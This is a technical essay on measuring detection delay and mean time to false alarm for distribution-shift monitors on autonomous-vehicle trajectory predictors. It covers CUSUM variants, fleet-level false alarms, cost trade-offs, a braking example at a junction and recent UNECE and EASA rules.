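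The fourth step is easy to neglect. For example, Guo and Su compared two tests under Markov switching. Mode-Aware CUSUM had a delay of 11.2 steps and an MTFA of about 2,240 steps, while an ordinary CUSUM had a delay of 18.7 steps and an MTFA of about 1,200. By the logarithmic law, raising the ordinary test's MTFA to about 2,240 steps would add about 1.6 steps to its delay, so the fair comparison is between 11.2 and about 20.3 steps.

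Comparing detection speeds can also favour the wrong test if the tests have different false-alarm rates. *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2020) compared two tests on 15 streams of 120 image batches, in which one kind of image replaced another halfway through. One test repeatedly compared the older and newer halves of a sliding window. The other considered every possible change point in the stream, with thresholds that kept the risk of a false alarm constant at each step. In one version of the experiment, with sudden changes, the sliding-window test took 5.7 batches on average to detect the change and the other test took 6.9, but the sliding-window test raised 43 false alarms and the other raised none. If both tests had the same MTFA, the sliding-window test could easily be the slower one.

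### Runs without an alarm and alarms before the change

Some runs will end before the monitor raises a false alarm, and the estimated MTFA depends heavily on how the engineer counts them. Suppose that the true MTFA is 3,000 steps, that each run lasts 3,000 steps, and that the risk of a false alarm is constant. About 37 per cent of runs then end without an alarm. Leaving them out gives an average of about 1,250 steps, and counting each as 3,000 gives about 1,900. The correct estimate is

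MTFA ≈ (total steps monitored in all runs, up to the alarm or the end) / (number of false alarms).

Guo and Su used 5,000 runs of 3,000 steps for each switching pattern but do not explain how they counted runs without an alarm. They report an MTFA of about 3,020 steps for the pattern in which the mode never changes. If they counted runs without an alarm as 3,000 steps, the average could be that high only if almost no run had an alarm. They may have used longer runs or a correction like the one above. If their figure of 2,240 steps is a plain average that counts runs without an alarm as 3,000 steps, the true MTFA is about 4,900 steps.

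Guo and colleagues define the MTFA with an extra factor that is 1 if the alarm comes before the change and 0 otherwise. In runs with a change, this would count every run without a false alarm as zero, so a monitor with fewer false alarms could seem worse. The usual definition requires that the change never comes, and in that case the factor has no effect.

The corrected formula assumes that the risk of a false alarm stays constant during a run, which an engineer can check by comparing the alarm rates early and late in the runs. A monitor that learns its baseline at the start of each trip may raise many of its false alarms in the first minute. A single average would not show this, so engineers should separately report the share of trips with an alarm in the first minute.

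False alarms also interfere with measuring the delay. With an MTFA of 2,240 steps and a change at step 1,000, about 36 per cent of runs will have a false alarm before the change. Counting those runs as zero delay would lower the average from 11.2 steps to 7.2. The engineer can leave those runs out, which gives the conditional delay, or restart the monitor after each false alarm and continue to the change, as would happen in service. If some runs end after the change without an alarm, the engineer may be unable to calculate the average delay, but can often still calculate the median or the share of changes detected within a deadline.

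Placing the change at the start of the run avoids early false alarms and is the worst case for CUSUM, but it is a poor choice for plain martingale tests, which become slower the later the change comes, and for monitors that need time to learn a baseline. It also hides the effect of processing data in blocks. DC-MMD decides only once every 50 errors, so its delay can vary by dozens of steps depending on where in a block the change falls. Random change times cover all these cases. The engineer can then average the delay separately for early and late changes, and for quiet and busy traffic, and report the worst group's average alongside the overall one. With many groups, the worst result is partly due to chance, so it is worth repeating that measurement on new runs.

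### How many runs are enough

The 95 per cent margin of error for an estimated MTFA is roughly 2/√*k*, where *k* is the number of false alarms observed. With 100 alarms, the margin is 20 per cent either way. With only 10, the true MTFA could be anywhere from about half to twice the estimate.

Delays are easier to measure, but detecting small differences between them still takes many runs. Over 500 runs, Guo and Su found average delays of 16.7 steps for DC-MMD and 16.4 for a robust CUSUM. If individual delays have a standard deviation of 8 steps, that 0.3-step difference has a standard error of 0.5 steps, so the experiment can't establish which test is faster.

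More runs don't help much if they reuse the same recordings. Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per method, but they had selected 2,500 test scenes from each dataset, and repeated draws can't add traffic that is missing from those scenes. Resampling whole scenes or drives gives a more realistic confidence interval because it avoids treating thousands of similar readings from one drive as independent evidence.

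Measuring a long MTFA directly takes a lot of driving. Estimating an MTFA of 1,000 hours to within 20 per cent takes about 100,000 hours of normal driving, or 3.6 billion readings at ten a second. A hundred test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 100 days. Running the recorded drives through a trajectory predictor and an ordinary CUSUM would take one computer about six months, at the 4.3 milliseconds per step that Guo and Su measured. If the engineer has a good statistical model of the prediction errors, simulating the CUSUM alone takes only minutes.

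With a slower simulator, the engineer can divide the work into stages. A CUSUM that resets to zero goes through cycles, each of which ends in a reset or an alarm. If the cycles are independent,

MTFA = (average length of a cycle) / (probability that a cycle ends in an alarm).

Suppose this probability is one in a million. A direct simulation would need 100 million cycles to produce about 100 alarms. Instead, the engineer can pick two intermediate levels so that the sum has a one-in-100 chance of getting from each level to the next. For each stage, the engineer simulates 10,000 runs, starting each from a state saved when an earlier run reached the level below. About 100 of these runs reach the next level. The three stages take 30,000 short runs, and the resulting estimate has a standard error of about 17 per cent.

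A third method is to measure the MTFA at low thresholds and extrapolate its logarithm linearly to higher ones. For a CUSUM with a correct model of normal errors, the natural logarithm of the MTFA should rise by about 1 for each unit of threshold. A smaller slope suggests that the model is wrong. But no extrapolation or simulation can account for kinds of normal driving that are missing from the data, such as a street parade or low sun on a wet road.

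### Why AUROC does not determine the delay

Many studies of out-of-distribution detection report two other measures. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen changed reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall is the share of normal readings flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95 per cent of changed ones. For DC-MMD, Guo and Su report an AUROC of 0.93 on freeway data and 0.84 on dense city traffic, with false-positive rates of 24 and 39 per cent. At ten readings a second, a rate of 24 per cent would produce more than two false alarms a second if every flagged reading raised an alarm.

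When computed on individual readings, AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall do not reflect how a monitor combines readings. For normally distributed scores whose mean rises by one standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.76 and the false-positive rate is 74 per cent, whether the monitor judges each score separately or adds up the evidence with CUSUM. But with an MTFA of 53 minutes, a monitor that judges each score separately takes 74 seconds to detect the rise, while one that uses CUSUM takes 1.7 seconds.

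Computing the AUROC from the CUSUM statistic itself does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how many changed readings the test recording contains. The statistic keeps growing after a change, so an hour of changed readings will give an AUROC close to 1 for any CUSUM that eventually detects the change. With only ten changed readings, the same monitor will get a much lower value.

The time between false alarms depends on how the false positives cluster. Suppose a monitor takes ten readings a second and 1 per cent of normal readings exceed the threshold. If these are evenly scattered, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 100 readings, or ten seconds. If they come in bursts of 100, a burst begins only about every 10,000 readings, or 17 minutes. Similarly, a recall of 95 per cent could mean that the monitor misses a few readings in every shift or that it misses one shift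 in twenty completely.

The AUROC also gives most of its weight to thresholds that no vehicle would use. An MTFA of 1,000 hours at ten readings a second allows one false alarm in 36 million readings, and the part of the curve with so few false alarms is too small to visibly affect the area. On the GRIP++ predictor, Mode-Aware CUSUM has an AUROC of 0.93 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.11, which means that roughly one in nine flagged readings, averaged over thresholds, was a changed one. That share depends on how common changed readings are in the test data, so it would be different on the road.

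Repeated testing can also raise the chance of a false alarm to an unacceptable level. Ackerman and colleagues simulated 100 normal readings and applied a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm probability after each reading from the twentieth onward. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in 23 per cent of simulations. They also argue that many studies use streams too short to reveal realistic false-alarm rates, and that one false alarm per 100 observations may be too many where one per 5,000 would be acceptable. In a car that takes ten readings a second, even one per 5,000 would mean a false alarm about every eight minutes.

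### Published figures in driving time

A "false-alarm rate" can mean the reciprocal of the MTFA, the share of normal readings above the threshold, the share of runs with a false alarm, or, as in the study by Ackerman and colleagues, the share of alarms that are false. Guo and Su define it as the reciprocal of the MTFA, so their rate of 0.034 for Mode-Aware CUSUM would mean one false alarm per 29 steps. But in their main comparison they report an MTFA of 2,240 steps, which is a rate of 0.00045, about 76 times lower. If 0.034 is instead the share of 3,000-step runs with a false alarm, the MTFA is about 87,000 steps.

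The "MTFA ≈ 2" in the DC-MMD study can't be a number of steps, because a monitor that works in separate blocks of 50 errors can't raise an alarm before step 50. It may be a base-10 logarithm or a number of blocks, both of which give 100 steps. For the "MTFA ≈ 1" in another experiment, the logarithm gives 10 steps and the number of blocks gives 50.

| Published figure | Steps | At 10 readings a second | At 2 readings a second |
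|---|---|---|---|
| Mode-Aware CUSUM, log MTFA of 3.35 | 2,240 | 3.7 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Ordinary CUSUM, log MTFA of 3.08 | 1,200 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Rate of 0.034 as the reciprocal of MTFA | 29 | 2.9 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Rate of 0.034 as a share of runs | 87,000 | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |
| DC-MMD, "MTFA ≈ 2" as a logarithm | 100 | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |

None of these would be acceptable on the road. The logarithmic law gives an idea of what a stricter limit would cost. One false alarm per 1,000 hours at ten readings a second is an MTFA of 36 million steps, so Mode-Aware CUSUM's delay of 11.2 steps would grow to

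11.2 × ln(36,000,000) / ln(2,240) ≈ 25 steps,

or 2.5 seconds. The same calculation would take DC-MMD from 17.5 to about 66 steps, but the two studies used different simulated errors, and DC-MMD's settings may not follow the logarithmic law at all.

Even under ideal conditions, this estimate is somewhat optimistic. For normally distributed readings whose mean rises by one standard deviation, CUSUM takes 10.25 readings to detect the change at an MTFA of 1,000. Scaling that delay to an MTFA of 36 million gives 26 readings, but the true value is about 31. The gap arises because ln γ / *D* overstates the delay at short MTFAs, so scaling from a short MTFA makes the evidence per reading look stronger than it is. Measuring the delay at two or more MTFAs and using the slope between them avoids this error.

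Heavy tails can worsen the trade-off far more if nothing caps the contribution of a single reading. For example, suppose a CUSUM is designed for a rise of one standard deviation, and errors in normal operation follow the scaled Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. The chance of an extreme error then falls only with the cube of its size. To keep single errors from causing a false alarm more than once in 1,000 hours, the threshold would have to be nearly 200 instead of about 17, and detection would take about 390 readings, or 39 seconds.

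Correlated readings carry less evidence, so each further reduction in false alarms adds more detection delay than it would if the readings were independent. Slow changes in traffic or weather can also limit the MTFA, which a short test can't reveal and a plot that stops at 3.7 minutes can't show. If a heavy but normal shower occurs once every ten hours and always sets off the alarm, the MTFA can't rise much above ten hours until the threshold is high enough that a shower no longer sets off the alarm.

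### False alarms across a fleet

With an MTFA of 1,000 hours, a private owner who drives an hour a day would get a false alarm once every three years or so, on average. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, all on the road at once, would get one every hour. If each vehicle drives 70 hours a week, reducing this to one a week would require an MTFA of 70,000 hours. Under the logarithmic law, the stricter limit adds only about six readings to the delay in the example, but it makes the MTFA 70 times harder to verify.

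The average rate of false alarms also does not show how many come at once. If the fleet works in one city and the first rain after a dry month affects every car, a hundred false alarms may arrive within minutes and overwhelm remote staff who can handle one an hour. An operator planning remote assistance therefore needs to know the largest number of simultaneous alarms in past data as well as the average rate.

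The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how often shifts occur. If a vehicle meets a real shift once in 100 hours, an MTFA of 1,000 hours gives about ten correct alarms for each false one. If shifts occur once in 10,000 hours, there are about ten false alarms for each correct one, and staff may start to ignore them. With an MTFA of 3.7 minutes, even if shifts occurred every 100 hours, there would be about 1,600 false alarms for each shift.

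### Balancing the costs

For a lasting shift without a sharp deadline, such as an hour of snow, an engineer can weigh the cost of false alarms against the cost of delay. Let *F* be the cost of one false alarm, *C* the cost of each reading of delay, and *S* the average number of readings between shifts. With an MTFA of γ, the average cost per reading is

*F*/γ + (*C*/*S*) × ln γ / *D*,

where *D* is the KL divergence. This is lowest when

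γ = *D* × *S* × *F*/*C*.

Suppose that a shift occurs every 100 hours, that *D* is 0.69 (the value implied by a delay of 11.2 steps at an MTFA of 2,240), and that a needless stop does as much harm as one second of delay, or ten readings. The best MTFA is then 0.69 × 100 × 10, or 690 hours, with a delay of about 25 readings. The harm from a needless stop and the harm from delay are both hard to estimate. A tenfold error in either estimate changes the delay by only about 3.3 readings, but it changes the number of false alarms tenfold.

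Ackerman and colleagues propose a similar score, with one penalty for each false alarm and another for delay, which grows to a maximum if the change is missed. They suggest that the false-alarm penalty should typically be at least as large as the maximum delay penalty, because a late but correct alarm is better than a false one. That makes sense when the response is to retrain an image classifier. In a moving vehicle, a late alarm may mean a collision, so the delay penalty would often be the larger one. In Ackerman and colleagues' experiments, the faster sliding-window test had the better score only when the false-alarm penalty was very small.

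### A junction 200 metres ahead

When harm is close, the cost of delay jumps at the moment when the vehicle can no longer stop. The time available for detection is what remains before harm after subtracting every other delay. Suppose that a car at 50 kilometres an hour enters a snow-covered street 200 metres before a busy junction. Its predictor forecasts three seconds ahead, and its monitor takes ten readings a second with an MTFA of 1,000 hours. If the fallback system needs half a second to take over and brakes gently because of the snow, the distances are:

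| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the true path behind the first bad forecast | 3.0 seconds | 42 m |
| Average delay of the test | 2.5 seconds | 35 m |
| Fallback system takes over | 0.5 seconds | 7 m |
| Braking to a stop at 2 m/s² | 6.9 seconds | 48 m |
| Total | 12.9 seconds | 132 m |

The car stops 68 metres before the junction on average. The test could take up to 74 readings and still be in time. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, it would take longer than that in at most about 4 of 10,000 cases. Lowering the threshold to get the published MTFA of 3.7 minutes would save only about 20 metres and cause about 16,000 times as many false alarms.

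The margin disappears if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each reading then carries a third as much evidence, so the average delay grows to about 75 readings, or 104 metres, and the car stops just past the start of the junction. A rate of two readings a second, as in ApolloScape and nuScenes, would also be too slow. The test would need about 23 readings, or 159 metres, and the car would stop after 256 metres. Taking readings more often helps only to the extent that the extra readings contain new information.

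Handing control to a human driver takes longer still. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car covers 139 metres, and no realistic threshold would raise the alarm early enough to make up for that delay. The car would have to slow down or stop by itself.

An engineer can measure the remaining time directly in simulated accidents. Lin and colleagues call this timeliness and define it as the number of time steps between the alarm and the violation of a safety rule. Their monitor looks five steps ahead, so five is the highest possible value. For a shift monitor, the engineer would choose the highest threshold at which the alarm still leaves enough time for the fallback in, say, 99 per cent of the accidents. The engineer would count runs with a shift but no accident separately, because an alarm in such a run is correct but may cause an unnecessary stop.

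### Two alarm levels and the fallback

A single threshold has to suit both mild and drastic responses. Guo and colleagues plan to study a tiered system of thresholds to prioritize critical warnings and filter out harmless anomalies. Crossing a lower threshold might make a car slow down a little and keep a greater distance, while crossing a higher one would make it stop.

With the *D* of 0.69 from the example, the average delay is about 15 readings for a lower threshold with an MTFA of one hour, compared with 25 for the higher threshold with an MTFA of 1,000 hours. The lower threshold therefore starts the mild response one second earlier, but it also causes one needless slowdown an hour on average. For a shift that gives only a tenth as much evidence per reading, the mild response starts ten seconds earlier, so having two levels is most useful for weak signals.

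The monitor also needs a rule for ending the response. Guo and Su reset both of Mode-Aware CUSUM's sums to zero after an alarm and continue monitoring, so one drive can contain several alarms. If the shift persists, another alarm should follow after a similar delay. A car that returned to normal driving after every reset would then keep switching in and out of its cautious mode. It would be safer to stay in the cautious mode until a fixed period has passed without another alarm.

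The fallback should not depend on the component that has failed. Many planners choose a path that avoids the forecast positions of other vehicles, and Guo and Su note that bad forecasts can invalidate the safety checks in such controllers. A fallback could instead allow for every movement a neighbouring vehicle could physically make in the next few seconds. This forces the car to drive slowly, which is acceptable for a short time but could be dangerous on a motorway. The harm attributed to a false alarm should therefore include the risk of a rear-end collision as well as the lost time.

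### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must also have an audited safety management system and continuously monitor and report the vehicles' performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

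The two instruments are a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, which combines virtual, track and road tests with a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at a March 2026 meeting that the drafts give more weight to how a manufacturer manages safety, to its safety case, and to how it tracks and reports the performance of vehicles in use. A draft guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates with thresholds for critical occurrences. These thresholds appear to define which events a manufacturer must report, not how quickly a monitor in the car must react.

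None of these summaries mentions a maximum detection delay or a minimum time between false alarms. In-service monitoring here means tracking how vehicles perform after deployment, and a manufacturer could presumably do much of it without a change detector in each car. The European Union's rules for automated driving similarly specify which data from vehicles in use the manufacturer must report to the approval authorities.

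Aviation guidance on machine learning is at an earlier stage. The European regulator's current concept paper (EASA, 2024) covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions under human oversight. EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation, as the landing-system research noted. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal as a first step, with a second planned for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

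EASA says the proposal is meant to support the use of AI in aviation and establish a regulatory framework for trustworthy AI. The agency expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety, but its summary gives no figure for detection delay or false alarms. Satellite navigation does have numerical limits on both. Until comparable limits exist for machine-learning monitors, a manufacturer would have to derive them from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, as in the junction example, and justify them to the authority that approves the vehicle.
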